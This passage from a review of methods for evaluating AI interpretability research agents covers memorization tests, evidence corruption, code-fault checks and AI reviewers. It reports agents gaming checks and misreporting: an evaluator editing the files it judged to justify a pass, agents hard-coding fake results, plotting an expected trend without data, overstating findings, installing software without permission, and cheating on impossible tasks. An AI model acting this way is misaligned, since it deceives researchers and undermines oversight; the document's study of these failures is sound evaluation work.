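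Scoring the final answer also ignores how the agent reached it. In one run on head 9.9, the agent saw that the head attended mainly to the person who was not giving anything. It wrote down five hypotheses, including a simple rule about word positions. It then tried prompts with other verbs, with the names in reverse order, and with three people. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, works only for human names, and favours the first candidate if there are several. The published explanation contains neither of the last two claims, so comparing the agent's answer with it gives no credit for them even if they are right. Haklay and colleagues consider such testing a key advantage of the agent over the pipeline, but none of their metrics rewards it directly.

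### What the models already knew

Haklay and colleagues used 18 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit as their reference, leaving out the backup name movers. They grouped these heads into six classes. Claude listed from memory all 16 heads in five of the classes, but wrongly added two to the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, was less accurate from memory. It attributed the work to Anthropic, gave the wrong title, and labeled two duplicate token heads as previous token heads.

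This wasn't apparent from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of the explanations didn't use the original paper's vocabulary, although the one-shot pipeline once described head 9.9 as having a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also got some components wrong, so an imperfect score is poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized the answers.

On the box task, Claude repeatedly said that it did not know the circuit. Without running anything, it still suggested that the model links each object to its box, finds the box in the question, and copies the object, which is broadly like the published mechanism. Informed guessing of this kind spoils the test in much the same way as memorization. It works because researchers have studied only a few simple behaviours, and each has few plausible mechanisms.

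### Adding noise to the evidence

To see whether the IOI explanations depended on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the systems saw them. For each tool they shuffled the numbers in the output and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) · original + α · permuted

The system receives the true result when α is 0 and only the shuffled result when α is 1. The shuffling applied to logit lens probabilities, attention weights, and the changes in probability after patching. Both systems ran three times at each of seven noise levels.

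Accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially for both the agent and the pipeline. The fall shows that neither system was simply reciting, since bad data led Claude to wrong answers even though it had the right ones in memory.

The flat part of the curve is much harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.5, "Mary" and a random word each get about 0.45. Anyone who has read the prompt can tell which word is the signal, and across ten prompts the random word keeps changing while the correct name keeps appearing. At α = 0.9, "Mary" gets only 0.09 and the random word gets 0.81. So accuracy might hold up at moderate noise because Claude remembers the circuit, or because the true pattern is still easy to see. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

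The fall in accuracy at high noise doesn't show that memory was useless when the data were clean. The agent was instructed to base its hypotheses only on experimental results, so it may have followed bad data while still using memory to choose between two explanations that fitted good data equally well. The published test covers only IOI, but the same test could be run on a circuit that Claude could not have read about. If accuracy there also stayed flat up to a noise level of 0.7, memory would not be needed to explain the flat accuracy on IOI.

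### Scoring groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where the heads read (called KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what they write (OV). After each swap they compare the model's next-token probabilities, Q, with the original ones, P. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their average, M:

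JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the distance between two heads is the mean over the two kinds of swap:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

They average this over 40 prompts for every pair of heads. A silhouette score then shows how well a proposed grouping fits the distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

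s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for a grouping is the average over its heads.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | Pipeline, mean (best) | Correlation with assignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
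| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The last column is a rank correlation (Kendall's τ), which is high when groupings that score better on swaps also agree more closely with the published groups. The year task is missing, presumably because its published heads all belong to one class.

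Published groups beat random ones on all five tasks, so the score measures something real. Both systems averaged close to zero, which is better than random but mostly worse than the experts. The scores varied a lot between runs, and a researcher could use them to choose the most coherent of several groupings.

For Pythia-160M the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Errors in the published labels may explain this, given the doubts about head 2.6. It could also be because four of the seven published classes for this task contain only one head, so there are no distances within those classes to measure.

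The method is also limited to attention heads, and it tests the grouping but not the description, so a perfect group of name movers would score just as well if it were labeled "punctuation heads". Two heads that hardly affect the output will look alike even if they do different things, because swapping them changes little. Nor does the method solve the memorization problem, since a model that remembers the published IOI groups can submit them and score 0.21, the same as the pipeline's best run. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, which seems about right.

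### A procedure for testing an agent

Nobody has a single test that settles whether an agent derived its answer, but several imperfect ones together can come close:

1. Before the agent starts, ask the same model in a separate session, with no tools, what it knows about the circuit. Ask for head numbers and roles, and score the answer.
2. Include circuits that the model cannot have read about, either unpublished or synthetic.
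3. Rename or alter the task so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.
4. Corrupt the evidence in a way that has a known correct reading.
5. Have the model guess each component's role without experiments, and compare the agent's score with the guess.

Asking a model whether it recognises a paper isn't enough, because its answer can be wrong in either direction. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of 180 papers, but when asked for the size of each paper's main effect, none of its answers fell within even the broader margin of error. Claude Opus 4.1 made the opposite mistake with IOI and did not mention a circuit it could recite.

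Searching the agent's logs and code for details it should not know also helps. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild AI tools for biology. It uses an LLM judge to look for non-obvious details of the original code in the transcripts, and a program to measure how much of the agent's code matches the original in runs of at least 25 tokens. Neither check is conclusive, as the paper acknowledges. When the agent is studying a circuit, a similar sign would be that it tests head 9.9 before any result has pointed to it, or uses terms found only in a particular paper.

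AgenticInterpBench avoids published answers by using synthetic circuits, though Khan and colleagues note that memorization remains a problem for naturally trained ones. Evaluators can also use results published after the model's training cutoff. *SciGame* (2026), in which agents try to discover scientific laws from simulated experiments, adds newly published relations for this reason. This reduces the risk of memorization but doesn't eliminate it, because it relies on the cutoff dates that developers report.

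In GPT-2 small, a researcher can shuffle the heads within a layer, along with their weights, without changing the model's behavior, because each layer adds its heads' outputs together. The name mover that was head 9.9 might now be 9.2. An agent that recites from memory will call the new 9.9 a name mover, while one that reads its results will not. The agent could still remember the list of roles, so the shuffle does not replace step 2.

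Tests in other fields suggest that changing the right answer is a good way to check whether an agent derived it or remembered it. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) used a famous dataset on job training, for which a model might remember the answer of $1,794. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by various amounts. The slope of the agent's estimates against the shift would be 0 if it always recited $1,794 and 1 if it tracked the shift perfectly. The slope was about 0.8, which rules out pure recitation. The estimates could still be poor, though. Even the best version of the agent had a median error of 52% on the harder of two comparisons.

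*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has agents order experiments in simulations of real laboratories. It changed the hidden truth while leaving the task description unchanged, and the agent's conclusion followed the new truth in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict.

Renaming can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people and places in documents with fictitious ones. Every model did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, even though the new documents contained the information needed. A drop after renaming is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also measures how well the model guesses under each set of names.

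In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions about gene activity in single cells and, for ten of the questions, replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The renaming lowered accuracy from 87% to 27%, close to chance, when agents didn't have the data, but hardly changed it when they did. Since the task was no harder for agents that analyzed the data, the renaming had mainly prevented them from answering from memory.

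**Corrupting the evidence.** Testing with random noise doesn't settle the doubt described above, because a system may detect the noise. Zhang and Li instead made targeted edits to the data. For each of 18 questions, they prepared one version with the evidence intact, one with it removed, and one in which it pointed to a different answer. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance. They counted an answer as grounded only if the agent was right on the intact data, changed its answer or flagged the problem when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new answer when the evidence pointed to it.

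The Claude agents were right 95% of the time on the intact data, but only 41% by this stricter standard. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and named it anyway as "the only option left". When the evidence was reversed, agents switched to the new answer in only 61% of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed the reversal in 93% of runs when the questions used coded gene names, compared with 58% when they used the real names.

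For head 9.9, a reversal could change the tool outputs so that the head appears to lower the score of the name it attends to. A grounded agent should then describe a negative name mover, or report that the results contradict what it knows. All the tools must return results consistent with the edit, and the files must contain nothing that reveals it. During development, an agent in Zhang and Li's study discovered an edit from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

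The person scoring the runs must also change the answer key to match the reversed data. LLM judges that had the original key nearly always preferred runs that ignored the reversal, even with a summary of the analysis to read. Telling them to grade whether the answer followed the evidence reduced this problem considerably but did not eliminate it. A judge also cannot tell from one ordinary run whether an agent derived its answer or remembered it, since two agents can produce identical logs on the true data and behave differently once the data changes.

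The guess-only baseline for causes of behaviour can also be applied to components. How much guessing matters depends on the test. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), where agents reproduce results from astrophysics papers, models forced to answer without tools for running code got less than 9% right. In *TwinLab-Bench*, the two models tested passed none of the tasks when they could not run experiments. But the Claude agents in Zhang and Li's study got 83% without the data, only 12 percentage points less than with it.

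The roles of components in a circuit are easier to guess than measurements because identifying them is closer to answering a multiple-choice question. Explaining 80% of the IOI heads correctly when the same model can guess 75% is much weaker evidence that an agent derived its answer than explaining half of a new circuit when guessing gets 10%.

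## Checking the code behind an interpretability result

An agent can base its answer entirely on its experiments and still be wrong, because its code may have measured something other than what the agent meant to measure. Up to 48% of HYVE's code runs crashed, but crashes are the smaller problem because an error message reveals them. Code that patches the wrong attention head still runs without an error and returns a plausible number.

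Four faults in the code are worth checking for routinely: the wrong layer or token position, a subset of the data that the report doesn't mention, a metric with the wrong sign or denominator, and a missing control. Researchers can catch many of them by running tests whose correct result they know in advance.

### Patching the wrong place

Token positions are easy to get wrong because people count words, and a word can be more than one token. If the tokenizer splits a name in two or the software adds a start marker, every later token shifts by one position. When prompts in a batch differ in length, the program pads the shorter ones, so their last position may hold padding.

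The clean and counterfactual prompts must also line up token for token, or the patch will copy information from one word to another. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models cope with corrupted prompts, compares each pair of prompts token by token and excludes pairs of different lengths. It skips patching for the two kinds of corruption that change the number of tokens.

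Software often stores the residual stream both before and after each layer, so "layer 9" can refer to either point.

The tests below use the IOI prompts from the first section. The clean and counterfactual prompts are identical up to the second "John", which the counterfactual prompt replaces with "Mary". As before, a score of 0 means the counterfactual output and 1 means the clean output.

| Test | Correct result | What it reveals |
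|---|---|---|
| Patch the counterfactual prompt with its own activations | Nothing changes | Code that saves from one place and writes to another |
| Restore the clean residual stream at every position of one layer | Score of 1 | A patch that never takes effect |
| Patch any position before the changed name | Score of 0 | Misaligned positions |
| Patch one head at one position and compare all activations with the unpatched run | The first change in the residual stream is at that layer and position | The wrong layer or position |

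Small differences from rounding are normal. The first two tests should both be run. If the patching function never runs, the first test still passes, because patching a prompt with itself should change nothing, and only the second test exposes the fault by scoring 0. Both tests pass if the code uses layer 8 throughout when the researcher meant layer 9, since restoring every position of any layer restores the whole answer. The last test catches that mistake, but it can't distinguish two heads in the same layer, so the code should also compare the head outputs directly.

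The third test works because GPT-2's activations don't depend on later tokens, so they are identical for the two prompts until the prompts diverge.

### Missing examples and misleading metrics

A program can drop data without anyone intending to hide it. An agent may limit a loop to a few examples while debugging and leave the limit in, or write an error handler that skips every prompt that fails. A fallback can also change the model under study. In one project described below, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium if another model failed to load. This is a reasonable way to keep a program running, but whoever writes the report has to state which model produced the results.

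To catch these faults, the code should print the model's name and the number of examples beside every result, and record how many examples each step discarded and why. The researcher can then compare the count with the size of the dataset. Leaving data out is fine if the researcher reports it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, for instance, states that it patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one.

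Metrics need their own tests. Without any patch, the clean run must score 1 and the counterfactual run must score 0. Swapping the two names in the metric must reverse the sign of the logit difference. The researcher should also check the score for one prompt by hand.

These tests can still miss a score inflated by a very small denominator. Suppose the clean and counterfactual logit differences are 6.0 apart on one prompt and a patch moves the output by 3.0, giving a score of 0.5. On a second prompt, the gap is only 0.1 and the patch moves the output by 0.4, giving a score of 4.0. The average score is 2.25, although the patch had a tiny effect on the second prompt. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 3.4 / 6.1, or about 0.56, which describes the two prompts much better.

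The choice of metric can make a result misleading even when the code is correct. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy can miss a component's contribution completely if it isn't large enough to change the top answer. They recommend recording several metrics for every patch and plotting them together.

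Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a circuit can seem complete because it omits components that work against the right answer. If a researcher finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones, the two omissions may cancel out, and the circuit may appear to recover all of the model's performance. They call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare all of the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, though this also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

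### Comparing a circuit with random components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the IOI circuit uses 26 of them. Removing any 26 heads might damage the model badly, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. The usual control is a random set of the same size. Keeping only the random set should preserve less of the behaviour than keeping only the chosen components, and removing it should do less damage than removing them.

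*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) turns the first comparison into a statistical test by estimating how often a circuit is more faithful than random circuits of equal size. The number of random draws matters because a set of heads that was itself picked at random would beat ten others about 9% of the time, but would beat 99 others only 1% of the time. It also makes sense to draw the random heads from the same layers as the circuit, because removing heads may do different amounts of damage in early and late layers.

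Researchers should run both comparisons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) first ablates everything outside the proposed circuit, then checks that ablating the circuit itself destroys performance. A circuit with twenty idle heads could pass both tests. A third test checks for minimality, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes as whether every component in the circuit is necessary.

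Beating random sets is a weak test, and faithfulness is not a reliable way to choose between circuits that pass it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automatic discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The circuit with higher faithfulness sometimes performed worse on new prompts, by an average of 11.75 percentage points in one setting. An agent that generates several candidate circuits should therefore compare their behaviour on prompts it didn't use to find them.

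### How MechEvalAgent reviews a study

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can check a whole study, including its code. The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, which Tan mentioned in his talk, runs on Claude Code. It performs execution-grounded review, meaning it runs the code and data behind a claim as well as reading the report.

The test covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. In ten, a research agent had tried to replicate known results, including the IOI circuit. In another ten, the agent had worked on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories by human researchers. All 30 came with code and a written account, and the agent-written ones also had a plan and the original instructions.

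MechEvalAgent fills in a pass-or-fail checklist with three parts:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Did the code follow the plan? Are the effects large enough to matter, the choices justified and the uncertainty reported? For agent-written work, it also checks whether the agent followed its instructions.
- **Reproducibility.** Does each block of code run and compute what it is supposed to? A fresh session then repeats the study from the plan and code without seeing the report. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree within 5%.
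- **Generalizability.** Does the finding hold for a new model or new data? The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case, and one success is enough.

Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and recorded a pass only if all three runs passed the item. This rule catches more faults than a single run would, but it also raises more false alarms. For example, if each run independently misses a real fault 30% of the time and wrongly fails sound work 10% of the time, the rule misses a real fault only 2.7% of the time but wrongly fails sound work 27.1% of the time.

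This partly explains the poor overall results. More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure. Many of the code errors were also minor, such as mismatched array shapes that the research agent fixed in the next block. More worryingly, all 20 agent-written studies failed to report error bars and significance tests properly, compared with four of the ten human repositories.

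### How well it agreed with people

Human reviewers used the same checklist and also ran the code. MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched theirs on over 80% of items. When Bai and colleagues took the majority verdict of the three runs instead of requiring all three to pass, agreement rose to 89.4%. Human reviews took 2.2 hours on average, from 1.0 hour for a replication to 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour for agent-written work and about an hour for human-written repositories.

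To see how much running the code helped, Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions, one that could read only the final report and one that could read the whole repository but couldn't run anything. The restricted versions' agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45% on average.

The comparison shows that these items require execution, but not that a reviewer without code would be fooled by bad work. Flipping a coin would give about 50% agreement, so 45% suggests a systematic bias, and Bai and colleagues report that the restricted versions failed too many items. A reviewer that has to judge whether code runs, but can't run it, may well answer "fail" when it can't tell. Allowing a third answer for unknown items would make the comparison fairer.

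The human reviewers found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. If all 138 issues are real, MechEvalAgent found 118 of them, or 86%, and the humans found 63%. If only the 87 that the humans found are real, MechEvalAgent found 77% of them.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If people and the agent find issues independently, the total number is about

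N = (87 × 118) / 67 ≈ 153

This would leave about 15 issues that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because issues that are hard for a person to notice are often hard for an agent too.

It is unclear how many of the 51 are real. The annotators were three of the paper's own authors, and each study had only one reviewer. They rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 for correctness and usefulness, but they rated only one of its three runs. A failure in any run counted, so the annotators may not have assessed some of the 51. An appendix gives an average of 4.57 issues per study that only the agent found, or about 137 in all, which doesn't match the figure of 51.

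Some disagreements are about coding style. MechEvalAgent often marked repeated code as redundant where the humans did not, and agreement on that item was only 30–40%. One of the 20 issues that only humans found is more serious. An agent had reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it covered a whole multilingual task, although the number came only from the translation part.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes changed the source files it was judging to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. When told to copy code exactly and run it again, it occasionally altered the copy. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. Because written instructions are not enough to prevent such edits, a reviewing agent should have read-only access to the original files, and a program should compare the files before and after the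 review.

### Two faults line by line

The first case comes from the agent's attempt to replicate the IOI circuit. The decisive line was:

`logic_diff_retain = circuit_diffs.mean() / baseline_diff * 100`

Here `circuit_diffs` holds the logit differences that the circuit produces on its own, and `.mean()` averages them. The code divides this average by `baseline_diff`, the full model's logit difference, and multiplying by 100 gives a percentage. ("Logic" is presumably a slip for "logit".)

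The result was −4.2%. A circuit that fully explained the behaviour would get 100%, and the published circuit gets 87%. The negative value means the agent's circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one. If the full model's logit difference was 3.56, as in the original study, the circuit's was about −0.15. The agent still wrote that the result strongly supported its hypothesis.

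Correcting a sign error wouldn't support this claim, since +4.2% is also close to zero. But the ablation code might be broken. A researcher could check by running the same line with no components ablated, which must give 100%, and then with the published heads, which should give a figure near 87% if the ablation method is the same. If both runs give the expected results, the agent picked the wrong heads.

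Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent repeated the published conclusion from memory, despite its own data. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction but also overstated the result, describing the circuit as worse than random. The circuit did worse than one with no preference would, but nobody had measured a random set of heads.

In another project, an agent studying how models handle unanswerable questions had run that control. It found that removing its circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. MechEvalAgent cited this number, while the human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

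The second case concerns the acronym task. The research agent measured how well its circuit's logits correlated with the full model's, using a loop that began:

`for ex in examples[:20]:`

In Python, `examples[:20]` means the first 20 items of the list, so the loop ignored the rest. It finished normally, and the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning the limit. MechEvalAgent's replication followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset and got 0.72. The difference is about 9% of the original value, above the 5% allowed, and it appeared in all three runs, but the human reviewer had missed it.

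The circuit did better on the full data, so the agent had no obvious reason to hide anything. The gap is also small for a sample of only 20 examples. If each example supplies one pair of numbers, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. But a reader who assumed the original estimate came from the full dataset would have thought it far more precise than it was.

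### What reviewers miss when they see only the paper

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews with and without the code on a larger scale. In its setup, ResearchArena, three coding agents wrote 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, including interpretability. An existing AI reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked each paper against its files themselves.

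| Writing agent | Manuscript-only score | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their code or results | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The score for the nine interpretability papers dropped from 5.06 to 4.22. Judged by the manuscript score alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. But that score barely separates good papers from bad ones. Papers that ICLR had accepted averaged 5.59, and those it had rejected averaged 5.34. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points between the two groups, partly because the conference used those scores to make its decisions.

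Different reviewers scored the papers with and without code access, so the lower scores with access don't prove that the code made the difference. Kimi Code was far more generous than Codex and gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2, higher than their manuscript-only score. A better test would have the same agents review each paper twice, once with the code and once without.

The results for individual papers are mixed too. A paper by Kimi Code reported results that the agent had hard-coded, with random variation added to imitate real runs. Its score fell from 4.40 to 2.67 when reviewers saw the code. A paper by Claude Code claimed to test 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. The reviewer who saw only the manuscript gave it 5.60, and the reviewers with code access still gave it 5.33. The people checking the papers found the discrepancy, so giving an agent access to the evidence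 doesn't guarantee that it will compare the evidence with the paper's claims.

The models in this study are no longer the newest, and current ones may have quite different mismatch rates. But good writing is still weak evidence that a paper's numbers came from the experiment.

### Tracing numbers and hiding them

A program can compare the numbers in a report with those in the results files at almost no cost. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), such a program flagged all 49 cases in which a report disagreed with its results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound explanation for 21.

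Such a program would miss Kimi Code's invented constants, because the paper largely matched the output. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a partial solution from X-ray astronomy, in which automatic checks search new code for 35 phrases that typically accompany invented results. The checks also flag random-number generators and hard-coded arrays for an AI reviewer from a different company, since both have legitimate uses.

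An agent that repeats an experiment should not see the reported results until it has finished, or it may copy them. MechEvalAgent works this way, and *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar rule for peer review. Its reviewing agent would get the code and a description of the algorithm, then run small versions of the most important experiments. These take less compute, but they can usually confirm the direction of an effect and not its size.

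*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that conferences run submitted code themselves before human reviewers begin, but the proposal has no test results yet. *FactReview* (2026) presents a working system that runs a paper's code to test its empirical claims. In a study with reviewers, the system's reports cut the average review time by 74.1% and raised the number of issues found per paper from 5.6 to 9.4. Some of the extra issues may not be real, so a team should measure how often such a system is right before relying on it.

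### Testing an AI reviewer with planted faults

The simplest way to do this is to plant faults in code and see which ones the reviewer finds:

1. Start with a small study that a person has checked and that passes the tests described above.
2. Make several copies. Plant a fault in some and leave the others alone. Each fault should run without an error and change the result.
3. Cover all four kinds of fault, including omissions such as a deleted control.
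4. Remove the version history and anything else that would reveal the edits.
5. Give the copies to the reviewer in random order, with the instructions it would get in real use.
6. Count a fault as found only if the reviewer identifies it. Have a person check every other flag, because some may be real faults that nobody had noticed.

Suppose that a reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted faults and raises 5 false alarms. (These numbers are invented.) Recall is the share of the faults that it found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right:

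recall = 7 / 10 = 70%

precision = 7 / (7 + 5) ≈ 58%

Ten faults are enough to identify a useless reviewer but too few to compare two decent ones, because the 95% interval for this recall runs from about 40% to 89%. Precision also depends on how many faults the code contains. If the same amount of code had contained only two, the reviewer would have found 1.4 on average and still raised 5 false alarms, for a precision of about 22%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring precision and recall separately. People judged 316 flags that an AI checker raised on real papers to measure its precision, and the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies to measure its recall.

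The unchanged copies matter as much as the faulty ones, because a reviewer that rejects everything has perfect recall. Zhou planted 65 defects in the astronomy code. The automatic checks stopped only 18 of them, and the AI reviewer stopped all but one of the remaining 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. Its approval is therefore strong evidence that a change is correct, since it approved 42% of the correct changes and only 2% of the defects that reached it. Its rejection is much weaker evidence of a defect, so someone has to look at the code to check.

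Clear instructions can reduce false alarms. Dong gave an AI reviewer code for individual steps of scientific problems and had it read each piece eight times. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct code, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the function to be checked, it flagged only 36.0% of the correct code, but the share of incorrect code it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Someone who wants an agent to check patching code should tell it exactly what that code is meant to compute.

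Giving the reviewer a structure also seems to help. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Code found 73.3% of the errors planted in machine learning papers when it followed a structured review, and 34.4% when it reviewed freely. Bai and colleagues had the opposite impression, that MechEvalAgent finds more issues without a checklist, but they call this anecdotal and give no numbers. A team could easily compare the two approaches on faults it has planted itself.

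Omissions may be the hardest faults to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. A missing control is also an omission, so it is better to require the random-component comparison by name than to rely on a reviewer to notice that it is missing.

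Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which accumulate when a team combines several reviewers. On general programming tasks, Dong's main reviewer found 30.0% of the faulty programs in eight readings and flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Combining 20 readings from three groups of models raised the share of faulty programs found to 48.2% and the share of correct programs flagged to 36.0%.

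## Supervising a research agent and avoiding over-reliance

Even a good reviewer misses some faults in a finished study, so it makes sense to prevent them while the agent is still working. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, published advice on this in *You and Your Research Agent* in October 2025, drawing on several months of work with agents, including one called Scribe. It gives examples from the company's own practice but no failure rates, and Goodfire now sells a research agent.

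In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it picked out is active on regions containing ribosomal RNA, and Goodfire's researchers had already described that feature in a preprint. Goodfire counts this as a rediscovery, and it may be, but Goodfire doesn't say whether the model running Scribe could have read the preprint.

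### What an agent needs to run experiments

Goodfire argues that most agents are better suited to writing software, where the goal is a program that keeps working, than to running experiments, where the goal is a valid conclusion. Developers have far more examples of good code than of good experiments to train agents on, more customers want software, and the best-known benchmarks test software tasks.

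Goodfire's main recommendation is to give the agent a live notebook. A notebook is a document of code blocks connected to a running Python session, so whatever one block loads stays in memory for the next. Most agents at the time wrote a script and ran it from the beginning. If a model takes five minutes to load and the next line contains a typo, an agent with a script must load the model again to test the correction, while an agent with a notebook can rerun just the block it corrected.

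With scripts, Goodfire also ended up with folders full of near-identical files, because its agents tended to write a new version instead of editing the old one. A notebook for each experiment, named with the time and a short description, keeps the code, plots and comments together for the reviewer.

An agent working in a live notebook session can run blocks out of order, or delete a block whose results are still in memory, and the saved notebook will then no longer produce the results it displays. The agent should restart the session and run everything from top to bottom before it reports a finding.

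The code should run in an isolated environment, because Goodfire has seen agents without permission to install software try to do so through the notebook.

Seer, an open-source library, provides much of this set-up. The researcher lists the models, files and software an investigation needs, and Seer starts a remote machine with them. An agent such as Claude Code then works there in a notebook that the researcher can watch. Because the set-up is code, another team can recreate it, and one researcher can run many copies in parallel. According to the documentation, a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on a GPU that costs about $1–2 an hour, so the computing costs about $2 at most, not counting calls to the agent's model.

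Seer also has a restricted mode, in which the agent can call only functions the researcher has defined. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a notebook for their feature-explaining agent but chose fixed tools, which they expected to be cheaper and to leave more readable transcripts. Fixed tools suit a job that repeats thousands of times, such as labelling features. For an open question, a notebook is the better default because the researcher cannot list every useful function in advance.

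**Project context.** An agent fixing a bug can find most of what it needs in the current code. In a research project, much of the knowledge is elsewhere, such as in a chat thread about an odd result or someone's memory of a failed idea. Goodfire calls the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation and doubts that any instruction file can make up for it. Such a file is still worth writing, because an agent that doesn't know an approach failed may well try it again.

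Agents also lose track of their own findings. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent made useful observations during runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, then neglected the early ones when it wrote its explanation. They report that giving it a tool to save observations and read them back before the final answer consistently improved the output.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner rely even more heavily on written memory in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents look for training methods that make a language model less prone to faults such as deception. Each iteration starts in a fresh session, and the agent reads a file of its past attempts and their scores.

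**A rule for stopping.** A software agent can stop when its tests pass, but an agent running experiments has no such signal. Goodfire finds that agents struggle to decide whether to accept a null result (no effect found) or try again. A limit ensures that the search ends. For example, HYVE gets three attempts per component, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study stop after 48 hours or when their scores level off. But an agent can reach its limit without answering the question, so the researcher should also decide beforehand what result would settle it.

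### How agents make results look better than they are

Goodfire describes its agents as biased towards optimism, and it names three failures that follow from this.

An agent that gets stuck may cut corners. In one of Goodfire's examples, an agent can't download a dataset, so it draws a figure showing the trend it expected. The agent may admit this in its notes, but a reader who sees only the figure has no reason to doubt it.

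Newer models still cheat or falsely claim success, at least when they cannot succeed honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates are probably lower on ordinary work, but a researcher often doesn't know in advance whether an experiment is possible.

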